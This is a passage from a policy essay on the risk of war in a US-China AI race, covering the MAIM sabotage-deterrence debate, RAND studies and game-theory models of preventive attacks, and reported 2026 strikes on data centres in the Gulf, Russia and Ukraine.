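The commenter under their article replied that the lead in months is a poor guide, because if progress speeds up sharply during a recursion, six months could separate two very different levels of ability. The commenter also suggested that theft could itself be a form of maiming, because it narrows the gap that makes the leader dangerous. This makes MAIM more plausible, since copying a model is less likely to start a war than destroying a building. But theft works only if the thief has enough computing power to use the stolen model.

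Even a determined attacker might achieve little, since the victim can restart an interrupted training run from an earlier copy. Abecassis notes for MIRI that Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, and the computers used for AI belong to many organisations and differ from one another. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

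Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage does not have to stop a project to be useful. A racing state would have to spend money and time protecting itself, which would slow it down even if no attack came, and it might drop the riskiest methods to avoid provoking one. Whether a delay is enough depends on what the attacker fears. If China were six months behind, a six-month setback to American laboratories would let it catch up and might ease its fear of a decisive American lead. But if China feared that anyone might lose control of superintelligence, the delay would only postpone the danger.

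Fear of retaliation could also make the threat hard to believe. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in its 2018 nuclear policy review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use similar American statements to argue that a vague threat can deter, since no rival has brought down the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. Both points can be true, but together they do little to support MAIM, because the more the American threat deters attacks on critical infrastructure, the harder it becomes for China to threaten American data centres.

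Training a large AI model is also a normal commercial activity today, and firing missiles at a rival's data centre to stop it would shock nearly everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand what superintelligence could do, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But attitudes towards nuclear weapons changed after they had destroyed two cities. With a recursion, governments might see no such demonstration until it was too late to respond.

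Delaney later split the argument into three premises and gave each a rough probability based on his own judgement. He put a 70% chance on China expecting near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gave a 60% chance that it would carry out sabotage that set American AI back by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that events would unfold as MAIM describes. His figures also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China would attack and the United States would not back down. Some of those cases would end in continued racing from better-protected sites, and some could end in war.

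### Whether anyone could see the danger in time

Even if sabotage works and leaders are prepared to order it, they still have to know when to do so. Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, thinks this is MAIM's greatest weakness and describes two possible mistakes (*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, 2025). American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, wrongly conclude that it was surging ahead, and start a needless conflict. Or they might miss a new way of designing AI models and discover China's lead too late.

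Spies can track chips, data centres and computing power, but these may be less informative than other evidence that is harder to count, because a better algorithm can let a laboratory build a more capable model with the same equipment. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that took far less computing infrastructure to develop than leading American ones, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Intelligence agencies would also have to watch many laboratories at once, some spread over several sites. Arnold thinks China has the easier task, because American laboratories are more open and less secure, while Chinese firms work closely with a state that can watch its own people.

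Surveillance can worsen the rivalry. A spy who learns how close a laboratory is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so the laboratory has good reason to keep spies out even when their findings would reassure the rival. A government might also spread false information to make its programme look less advanced. If the other side found out, it would have grounds to suspect the worst.

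Abecassis, writing for MIRI, raises a related difficulty. AI developers themselves cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and a model can gain abilities after its main training, as people refine it or give it new tools. A foreign government must judge this from much further away. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because the threat is supposed to respond to a red line, but without inspections nobody can tell whether a rival has crossed it. A state could avoid this by making a threat unconnected to dangerous AI, but that would amount to blackmail and make war more likely.

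His essay recommends drawing the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Inspectors could see these more easily than a change in an AI system's behaviour, and there would be time to respond to a violation. But a limit on large data centres would also catch projects that nobody considers a threat. MIRI accepts that such a limit would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

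Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time between the start of a recursion and superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals time to act. If the time turns out to be shorter, they say, the same inspections could support an earlier red line. They also argue that a red line need not be precise, because laws often require people to behave "reasonably" and people mostly manage to obey them. But courts can settle afterwards what counts as reasonable, and nobody could do that for two governments in the middle of a crisis. A vague red line is also more dangerous when neither side can check the facts.

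### Whether the doctrine invites attacks

Rehman and colleagues fear that MAIM would help cause the attacks it is supposed to prevent. Each side would study the other's AI projects for signs of danger, knowing that the other was doing the same, and might start a war over a misunderstanding. They call this a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how such a war could start. If each government thinks that the other will attack as soon as it sees a breakthrough coming, each has a reason to attack first, like Fearon's gunslingers.

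Hendrycks and Khoja respond that their critics blame MAIM for a fear that superintelligence causes. They argue that governments would have the same poor information and the same reasons to attack if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. They believe that agreed warnings and inspections would give states steps to take before going to war. They also deny that sabotage would be aggression, because in their view the state that seeks total dominance has already started the conflict.

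Hendrycks and Khoja are right that abandoning MAIM would not remove the commitment problem, but a doctrine can still change how states behave. Once leaders have publicly promised to attack in certain circumstances, doing nothing makes them look weak. Armed forces prepare plans and tools for the attack, which the other side may notice, and each side learns to see ordinary progress as dangerous. Their reply also depends heavily on the agreements they hope to build around the threat of attack, and rivals might well threaten each other for years before reaching those agreements.

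Mazarr thinks the danger is less acute. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. He says neither American nor Chinese officials seem, so far, to expect a sudden strategic defeat. If he is right, adopting MAIM would lead governments to fear a moment that will never come. But he accepts that perceptions matter as much as reality, and that a government that expected a sudden leap might act on that belief.

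### A crisis

Suppose that Chinese intelligence learns that an American AI company has moved much of its computing power from customers to internal research. One source claims that AI systems are now running the company's research without human help. This could be the start of an intelligence recursion, or it could be an ordinary large training run and an employee who likes to boast. (Hendrycks and his co-authors imagined the roles reversed in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, with Beijing in the lead and close to self-improving AI.)

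Chinese leaders put the chance that the report is true at 40%. To illustrate their choice with invented numbers, suppose China would lose 100 if the United States dominated it, and 20 from retaliation and lost trade if it attacked the company. Suppose also that an attack would have a 60% chance of stopping a real recursion. If China does nothing, its expected loss is 0.4 × 100 = 40. If it attacks immediately, it loses 20 and still faces domination if the report is true and the attack fails, so its expected loss is 20 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 100 = 36. Attacking looks slightly better, even though the company is probably doing nothing dangerous.

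China would do better to wait for good evidence. If a recursion takes a year and spies need three months to learn the truth, China can wait and attack only if the report proves correct. Assuming that a later attack would work as well as an early one, China's expected loss falls to 0.4 × (20 + 0.4 × 100) = 24. But if the recursion takes six weeks, China must decide using the evidence it already has.

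MAIM could prevent an attack here. Beijing might privately warn Washington that the report describes something China has said it will not tolerate, and ask for an inspection. If the company is doing ordinary work, the inspectors can say so and the crisis ends. If the report is true, the warning may persuade the American government to rein in the company, and a limited act of sabotage could show that China is serious without destroying anything very important. The company might also never have tried a recursion, because its government had foreseen such a crisis.

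The doctrine could just as easily make matters worse. American officials may take the warning as a sign that sabotage is coming. They may refuse inspectors, who could steal the company's methods, and tell the company to hurry. To Chinese leaders, the refusal looks like an admission. If they now think the report is 60% likely to be true, doing nothing has an expected loss of 60 and an immediate attack a loss of 44. The advantage of attacking is then 16, four times what it was before. Meanwhile American officials, who expect an attack, may consider disabling the Chinese forces that would carry it out.

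Faster progress makes a peaceful outcome harder to reach at each stage. The first signs of a recursion may come only weeks before its results, so analysts have to judge them before finding a second source. Diplomats who might arrange an inspection in three months cannot do it in ten days. A small act of sabotage is useful only if there is time to see how the other side responds, so leaders in a hurry may skip it and begin with something more violent. The Americans also have less reason to stop if they are a few weeks from an advantage that would end the threat.

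The loss China expects from attacking matters as much as the pace of the recursion. With these numbers, China prefers attacking immediately to doing nothing if the probability that the report is true exceeds that loss divided by 60. If the loss is 20, the threshold is one in three. If fear of nuclear retaliation raises the loss to 50, the threshold rises to 83%, so China holds back when it thinks the report is 40% likely to be true, even if the recursion will take only six weeks.

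The measures meant to make sabotage less deadly also reduce the attacker's losses. If remote data centres and an understanding that sabotage is tolerable reduce China's loss from attacking to 10, it would attack on a suspicion of just 17%. Each attack would do less harm, but governments would be willing to attack on much weaker evidence. Supporters of MAIM could reply that a threat is easier to believe when the attacker would lose less by carrying it out, so fewer states would race. The example cannot show which effect would be larger, since it takes the American company's behaviour as given.

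### The humanitarian case if MAIM is right

The humanitarian case for speed assumes that a country can have the benefits of AI sooner by trying harder. If MAIM is right, this holds only until the country's rivals become alarmed. A crash programme that would have brought new medicines a year earlier brings them only six months earlier if it provokes sabotage that delays it by six months, and no earlier if the sabotage delays it by a year. Any count of the lives the programme might save has to allow for the chance that rivals will delay or stop it.

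This does not apply to every kind of acceleration. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tolerate ordinary uses of AI, and a hospital that uses an existing model to read scans threatens nobody. If most of the medical benefit can come from such uses, the sick would lose very little under MAIM. But if the greatest gains need AI systems that can do a scientist's work, those systems could probably do AI research too, and a rival could not easily tolerate the scientific work while forbidding the AI research. MIRI thinks that abilities at the frontier advance together, which is why Abecassis would limit AI earlier and accept the delay.

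Delaney compares three outcomes. MAIM could lead to a nuclear war, it could lead the United States and China to negotiate a long joint slowdown, or China could do nothing while the United States raced to superintelligence alone. He thinks the best outcome depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely it is that superintelligence can be made safe, and how good a future shared with China would be, and that reasonable people can disagree greatly about all three. A humanitarian account would also count the deaths from disease and poverty during the slowdown against the peaceful outcome. These deaths are not a reason to prefer a race that would end in sabotage, because sabotage would delay the medicines too. Someone who believes that MAIM describes the world should therefore compare an agreed delay with one that a rival imposes by force.

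If Wildeford and Delaney are right that sabotage would mostly fail, that only partly restores the case for speed. A racing country could keep more of the benefits it hoped for, but a frightened government might attack anyway, and the attack would kill people without slowing the AI project that the government feared.

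## RAND's assessment of a preventive attack over AI

The debate over MAIM does not show how likely a government is to attack a rival because it fears the rival's AI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether AGI could tempt states to go to war, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. They set aside whether AGI is near and considered the political consequences if rapid progress continued. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to start a war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

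### How they reached their findings

Burdette and Demelash think a preventive attack is most likely when a state expects a large shift in power that will leave it vulnerable to a hostile rival, and believes force is a cost-effective way to stop the shift. They consider four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. These are the expected shift in the balance of power, how well each way of preventing it would work, what each would cost, and whether leaders regard conflict with the rival as inevitable.

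The same shift in power drives the commitment problem, and its speed matters as well as its size. If AGI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack. The means of prevention usually involve a trade-off between effectiveness and risk. Malware is cheap and deniable but may achieve little, while missiles might destroy a data centre but invite retaliation. An attack is tempting only if leaders think they have found an option that would work without unacceptable consequences.

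A simple model of bargaining compares war with peace, so it can miss the effect of believing that war is inevitable. A leader who expects a war anyway compares war now with war later. If a war would do a state 50 units of harm whenever it came, and its leaders think one is 80% likely even if they don't attack, they already expect 40 units of harm, so attacking now adds only 10. Burdette and Demelash also count excessive demands from a rival that has grown stronger as conflict, so leaders can reason this way without expecting an invasion.

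The study applies the framework to three scenarios for preventive military action. Its findings are structured judgements, because there are no known preventive attacks on AI programmes to count. Fuhrmann and Kreps, by contrast, could count past strikes on nuclear programmes. Other analysts could use the same four variables and reach a different view. The study also puts no number on "low", which could mean a chance of one in twenty or one in a thousand.

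The estimate is low partly because leaders would attack only under demanding conditions. In a passage that Clark quotes, the researchers say that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they expected AGI to shift power decisively and irrevocably, leaving them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction. The leaders would also have to think that force could prevent this without setting off a general war that would be just as fatal. If these were four independent beliefs, each as likely as not, a leader would hold all four only one time in sixteen. The true chance would be higher because the beliefs are related. A leader who expects AGI to transform warfare will probably also expect the advantage to last.

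In the abstract of the working paper, both findings are about war. In the abstract of the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the probability of war is still low, but the second finding is now that a state is relatively more likely to carry out preventive *attacks* to keep a monopoly. An attack need not lead to war, as when Syria did not respond to the bombing of its reactor in 2007, so someone could accept that war is unlikely and still expect attacks. The difference matters when counting lives, because an attack that the victim does not retaliate against may kill a few dozen people or nobody, while a war between great powers could kill millions.

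### Keeping a monopoly and preventing one

If the United States were about to develop AGI and China were well behind, China could attack American data centres to prevent a monopoly. Or the United States could develop AGI first and then attack Chinese laboratories when they were about to catch up. Burdette and Demelash think the second kind of attack is more likely.

The four variables suggest some reasons. A state that has AGI knows what the technology can do, while a state that is behind has to guess. The state with AGI may also have better cyberweapons and defences, so its attack would be more likely to succeed and the retaliation might do less harm. China, in this example, would be attacking a rival that might soon be much stronger and would hold the attack against it.

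There are also reasons to doubt the finding. A state that loses a monopoly returns to rough equality, which it has lived with before, but a state that fails to prevent one might be at its rival's mercy. By that reasoning, the state that is behind has more to fight for. The United States also had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. On the other hand, it later attacked nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran, and Israel, which most experts believe has nuclear weapons, attacked sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Both were trying to keep an adversary from getting nuclear weapons, but none of their targets had them, and China does.

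If the finding is right, the danger of war would continue after someone won the race, because the winner would have a lead to protect and rivals trying to close it. The more valuable the lead seemed, the more tempted the winner would be to use force to keep it. People who want the United States to hurry often assume instead that the risky period ends once somebody gets AGI.

### Whether AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence

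Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to expect the probability of war to be low. James Fearon, whose 1995 paper explained the commitment problem, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI would not give any state a perfect defence against nuclear attack or a reliable "splendid first strike", an attack that destroys an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. A state could not safely invade a rival with well-protected nuclear weapons, even if AGI had given it a huge advantage in wealth and conventional forces. If Fearon is right, losing the race could do a nuclear power great harm but would not expose it to conquest, so its leaders would have much less reason to risk a nuclear war to avoid losing.

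One reason he gives is that a disarming strike is extremely complex and nobody can test one realistically. An attacker can practise tracking its own submarines or shooting down its own missiles, but the whole plan has to work the first time, against people who are trying to defeat it. Defenders can also put out decoys, move their forces at random and disconnect important computers from outside networks. If missiles became unreliable, they could deliver warheads in other ways, such as hiding one on a ship.

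Destroying all of a large missile force requires near-perfect reliability. Suppose a state has 100 missile launchers and an attacker can destroy each one with 99% reliability. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so at least one launcher would probably survive. To have a 95% chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need about 99.95% reliability against each. It would take roughly 6,000 successful tests in a row to be 95% sure of that reliability. A hundred convincing decoys would double the number of targets.

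This calculation assumes that each launcher survives or fails independently, which may not be true. An attacker who exploited a single flaw in the network that carries launch orders could disable all 100 at once, and an advanced AI might be good at finding such flaws. But testing the attack on the real network would risk revealing it, and the defender might have a backup unknown to the attacker.

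Fearon's conclusion conflicts with Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that sole control of superintelligence might let a state escape nuclear deterrence. Decoys that work today might fail against a sensor the defender did not know was possible. In Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the defender can respond by expanding its arsenal, keeping its forces on higher alert or finding allies, but the attacker can get round each countermeasure faster than the defender can adopt new ones. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI could escape nuclear deterrence in two to five years.

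A rival is unlikely to do nothing for two to five years. The leading state would probably have to keep its lead for much of that time, but Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025. If Pimpale is right, nuclear deterrence might fail eventually, but other governments would have some time to see the danger and respond. Some of their responses would be dangerous too. Larger arsenals on higher alert would make a disarming strike harder but an accidental launch more likely. Fearon's case is stronger for the next few years than for a long period in which one state stays far ahead, and nobody can test either view in advance.

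Fearon's argument also has limits that do not depend on how good AI becomes. It covers states with well-protected nuclear weapons, so it applies less well to a country with a small or exposed arsenal, and not at all to a country without one. It also mainly concerns conquest. A nuclear arsenal does not stop a rival from hacking a laboratory, and a government might risk a limited attack because it expects fear of nuclear war to keep the response limited too. Fearon is more concerned that AGI would help individuals and small groups to make weapons of mass destruction, or to turn a country's people against one another.

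### What leaders believe

Even if a disarming strike is impossible, leaders may fear one. In the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage, another contributor, expects that a government that thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike first.

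Fearon's point about testing helps less here than it first seems, because neither side can show whether a disarming strike would work. That uncertainty would deter a cautious attacker, but it might make a frightened defender more afraid, especially if its advisers could not explain what the rival's AI was able to do. The best evidence that deterrence still held would be a failed attack.

Burdette and Demelash similarly think an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", a phrase Clark quotes. They think the odds rise further if leaders expect rapid change and a lasting advantage from being first. Clark thinks this makes it hard to know what to tell policymakers, because a government that understands how powerful AI may become can prepare for it but is also more likely to attack. He still finds it natural to inform them, though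 he doesn't think the case for doing so is airtight.

Some people who urge governments to hurry spread these beliefs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* series, that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. That war showed what better technology can do in a conventional battle, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether China or Russia could be conquered. Chinese leaders who read the essay might take it as a description of American intentions.

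Mueller and his colleague David Frelinger made a related point in *AGI Rideout*, a RAND podcast from September 2026. Mueller warned against treating the competition as a race that one state must win and so dominate the world, because governments then neglect ways to keep the race stable. Frelinger spoke of "self-induced fears" about AGI. They worry that expecting a decisive prize could cause a war even if no such prize exists.

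Mueller sorts the ways of preventing an attack into three groups. A state can protect or hide its AI facilities, so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed. It can threaten to retaliate, so that attacking looks more dangerous. Or it can offer its rivals reassurance or a share of the technology, so that they have less to fear from leaving it alone. He sees a particular problem with retaliation, because everyone would know about a large missile strike, but a state might be unable to prove who hacked a laboratory or killed one of its engineers. Covert attacks, which governments would find most tempting, are therefore also the hardest to deter by threats.

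### The Manhattan trap

The belief that makes an AI race attractive may also make it dangerous. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, consider the argument that the United States should race to superintelligence because whoever gets there first will have a decisive military advantage. They grant the premise and ask what America's rivals would do if they believed it too.

They argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if military capability leapt very quickly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and only if it overcame nuclear deterrence, since otherwise the victim could still retaliate. The case for racing also assumes that governments understand all this and want above all to survive. But a Chinese government that understood it would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to China's survival, and might risk a war to stop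 the project.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but the argument for racing assumes that they do. The project might be secret, but it would probably be too large to hide. Or the rivals might believe that they could still win, and so have less reason to attack. But that requires a close race, which the United States could not be confident of winning.

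The obvious objection is that an attack on the United States could bring nuclear retaliation, which would be no better for China than American domination. They answer that China might attack in a limited way, with malware or conventional weapons, and expect any war to stay limited. They call such an attack preemptive, though it would be preventive in the sense used here. They also suggest that having a non-nuclear option could make an attack more likely, because a non-nuclear attack would seem less likely to provoke a full-scale response.

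This is a strong argument against people who want a crash programme because they expect a decisive prize, but it is weaker as a prediction. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, the race and an attack are both less valuable, and both sides could relax if they knew it. The argument also centres on an attack by a state that is behind, which RAND's Burdette and Demelash consider less likely than an attack by a state trying to keep its monopoly. Katzke and Futerman would presumably reply that Burdette and Demelash were judging what real leaders might believe, while they themselves were working out what leaders would do if they fully accepted the case for racing.

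The argument also doesn't apply directly to someone who wants faster AI for medicine. That person doesn't have to believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest, and Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a race to superintelligence from an effort to keep a general lead in technology. But a rival country can see the data centres and the spending without being able to see the motive behind them.

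### A leader who is unsure

Few leaders are likely to be certain that the prize exists. One adviser may tell a president or general secretary that superintelligence will decide everything, and another may call it a sales pitch. Under that uncertainty, racing insures against the danger with much less sacrifice than an attack would require.

This example of how that could work uses invented numbers, like those in the crisis described earlier. A government would lose 100 if a rival dominated it. Racing means a loss of 5 and halves the danger, while an attack means a loss of 20 and removes 60% of whatever danger remains. Let p be the probability that the prize is real and that the rival will win it if the government does nothing.

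If the government does nothing, it expects to lose 100p, where p is how likely its leader thinks the prize is. If it races, it expects to lose 5 + 50p, which is better once p is above 10%. If it also attacks, it expects to lose 25 + 20p, which is better than racing alone only when p is above 67%. A leader who puts p between 10% and 67% should therefore race but not attack. Believing the prize is likely makes both racing and attacking more attractive, but attacking requires much more confidence.

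If the government is instead so far behind that racing would not help, its expected loss is 100p without an attack and 20 + 40p with one, so attacking is worthwhile once p is above 33%. At p = 50%, a government would therefore attack if it were hopelessly behind but not if the race were close. This supports Katzke and Futerman's point that rivals are less dangerous when they think they can still win, and it suggests that a large lead can provoke an attack even from a government that doubts the prize is real.

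The expected losses from retaliation matter here, as they did in that crisis. If leaders expect to lose 50, a government in a close race never attacks. If they expect to lose only 10 because the attack is deniable, its threshold for attacking falls from 67% to 33%, and the threshold for a government that is far behind is lower still. So a leader is most likely to fall into the Manhattan trap when they are unsure, far behind, and think a limited attack would go unpunished.

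The two governments may also disagree about how likely the prize is. American leaders might race because they think it is 20% likely, while Chinese leaders see how hard the Americans are working, conclude that Washington must know something, and put the likelihood at 60%. The Americans would be racing as a precaution, but to the Chinese it would look like a bid for dominance.

A single probability may not capture how uncertainty affects leaders' decisions. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* uses the history of power shifts and nuclear proliferation to examine when leaders would attack a rival's AI programme. It suggests that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to act especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the size and nearness of the danger remain unclear. The historical cases include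 both reactions. Robert Johnson's doubts about the Chinese bomb favoured waiting, while Israel attacked Osirak rather than wait to see what Saddam Hussein would do with it.

### Game-theory models of the race

RAND researchers have also modeled the race mathematically. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two identical countries that each choose once, at the same time, between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one develops AGI. Being first is worth more than being second, but accelerating brings risks, including instability between great powers that ends in conflict.

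An example with invented numbers shows what difference the risks make. Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the country that develops it first and 20 to the other. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, and a country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance. AGI developed in haste also does expected harm to both countries, some of it through war. The table gives a country's expected payoff when that harm is 20 and when it is 40.

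| What the countries do | Harm of 20 | Harm of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the normal pace | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 68 | 52 |
| Only the other accelerates | 20 | 4 |
| Both accelerate | 40 | 20 |

When the harm is 20, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and end up with 40 instead of 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the harm is 40, each country prefers the normal pace if it expects its rival to keep to it, but accelerates if it expects its rival to accelerate. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, and they think the race to superintelligence is one. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when the harm passes 30.

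So leaders who took the risk of war seriously might find it easier to hold back together. Abraham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the risks of acceleration in general: cooperation is more stable when the perceived costs exceed the advantage of being first, though countries may still race. But war is only one of several costs in their model, and neither country can choose to attack the other, so the model doesn't show whether racing would lead to war.

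Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, comes closer to that question with a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in the simplest version each does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other does the same, so both do. He then adds "wonder weapons" that might follow from a breakthrough in AGI, repeated rounds of play and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition fiercer and less stable. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when he includes shared dangers, such as misaligned or widely available AGI.

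Repeated rounds do not help, even though people often cooperate more when they expect to meet again. The prospect of AGI may partly explain this, since a state that expects to win for good has less to fear from later rounds. In a model by Sytsma and Moon, from RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, two states repeatedly choose whether to hold back, race openly or cheat in secret until AGI arrives. The threat of punishment can deter cheating, but less so as AGI seems to get closer, because less time is left to punish anyone. If cheating gained a state 20 points and punishment took away 5 a year, for instance, the threat would work only when AGI was more than four years away. In a crisis shortly before AGI, peaceful penalties might no longer work, leaving governments with force as their main threat.

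These models help identify which assumptions matter, but the assumptions determine the results. If a researcher assumes that sabotage benefits each player, rational players in the model will sabotage each other. Root's finding shows that mutual sabotage follows from a plausible set of payoffs, not that Washington and Beijing have those payoffs.

### The Breakwater game

People sometimes behave differently from the players in a mathematical model, and RAND has begun to study this with a game called Breakwater. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, published on 29 April 2026, describes the problem the game addresses. The United States or China might try to improve its prospects in the race by attacking parts of the other's AI industry with military force, cyberattacks or other means beyond normal peacetime competition. Such attacks might escalate into a war.

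The game's designers want to know when competitors would resort to preventive action, including cyberattacks and military force, to slow a rival down. They also want to know how players' beliefs about the path and timing of AI development affect the risks they will take, and what makes the competition more or less stable over time. These questions closely follow the reasoning of Burdette and Demelash and of Mueller, and a game can put them to people who must decide with limited information while an opponent reacts.

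RAND rightly presents its findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. A game can reveal a move nobody had thought of, or show that a warning meant to calm the other side frightens it instead, but it cannot show how often real leaders would act the same way. The players know that nobody will die, and the designers decide how AI progresses. The earlier war games that Abecassis described have the same weakness.

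None of this work measures the probability of war. Burdette and Demelash judge it to be low but give no figure, the models calculate the consequences of payoffs their makers chose, and a few plays of a game cannot provide a rate. The risk depends heavily on how many American or Chinese leaders believe in a decisive prize, which none of these studies measured. The studies also do not estimate how much the chance of war would rise if AI arrived five years sooner, which a humanitarian case for speed would need.

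## Iranian strikes on Gulf data centres in March 2026

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to businesses and governments. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes this as the first documented time that a military operation deliberately targeted commercial data centres of this kind.

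### The strikes

Iran answered the attacks of 28 February with hundreds of drones and missiles against neighbouring states. On 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In a notice that 404 Media quoted, AWS put the first impact at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time (4:30 p.m. in the UAE), but Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia, in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, written for the British defence institute RUSI, say the drones came before sunrise. They also say that a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, that morning, although AWS dated the outage there to 2 March.

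AWS at first said only that "objects" had struck a building and started a fire. Firefighters shut off the mains power and the generators while they put it out. The Stack reported that AWS took nearly 36 hours to mention drones. AWS then described structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from the firefighting.

AWS divides each region into at least three availability zones, each with its own power and cooling, so that customers' services can keep running if one zone fails. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. According to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, the attacks disrupted roughly 60 AWS services. Three large Emirati banks reported problems, as did the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem and the payments companies Hubpay and Alaan (Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*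 gives a longer list). Several of the consumer apps soon worked again, according to EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon*.

AWS first expected to need at least a day to restore power to the data centres, but by 30 April it expected to need several months. In mid-September it announced that it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of the UAE zones, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Most customers in Bahrain had moved their work elsewhere before a second zone there failed in April. AWS says it has exhausted every option for recovering what the remaining customers had there, and it will give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. AFP noted that Amazon did not say in March whether the strikes had injured any of its staff. Press reports mention no deaths at the three sites.

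### Threats and attacks since

About ten days after the strikes, Tasnim, a news agency tied to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), published a list of regional offices and data centres that it called legitimate targets. NDTV reported that they belonged to Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, IBM, Oracle and Palantir. In late March the IRGC named 18 companies, including G42, the leading AI company in the UAE. The IRGC later claimed an attack on an AWS building in Bahrain, and a Bahraini ministry confirmed a fire, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026).

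Iran's threats continued in October, when the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish governments and investors that help AI companies he considers complicit in attacks on Iran. According to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued, despite sharply higher insurance costs and some delays. Some foreign developers' boards have become more cautious about adding to their investments.

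Meanwhile, Russia and Ukraine began attacking each other's data centres. On 23 September a Russian strike on a Kyiv data centre cut off the internet for about 100,000 households. Between 8 and 18 October Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, as well as one that Sberbank was building and one belonging to the social network VK (The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes*). DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026), from a research group at Aalto University and the University of Oxford, reports that the outages affected taxi apps, digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors. Ekonomichna Pravda's *Після ударів по дата-центрах росіяни резервують потужності за кордоном* reported that Yandex later recovered about 97% of its cloud customers' data and lost the rest.

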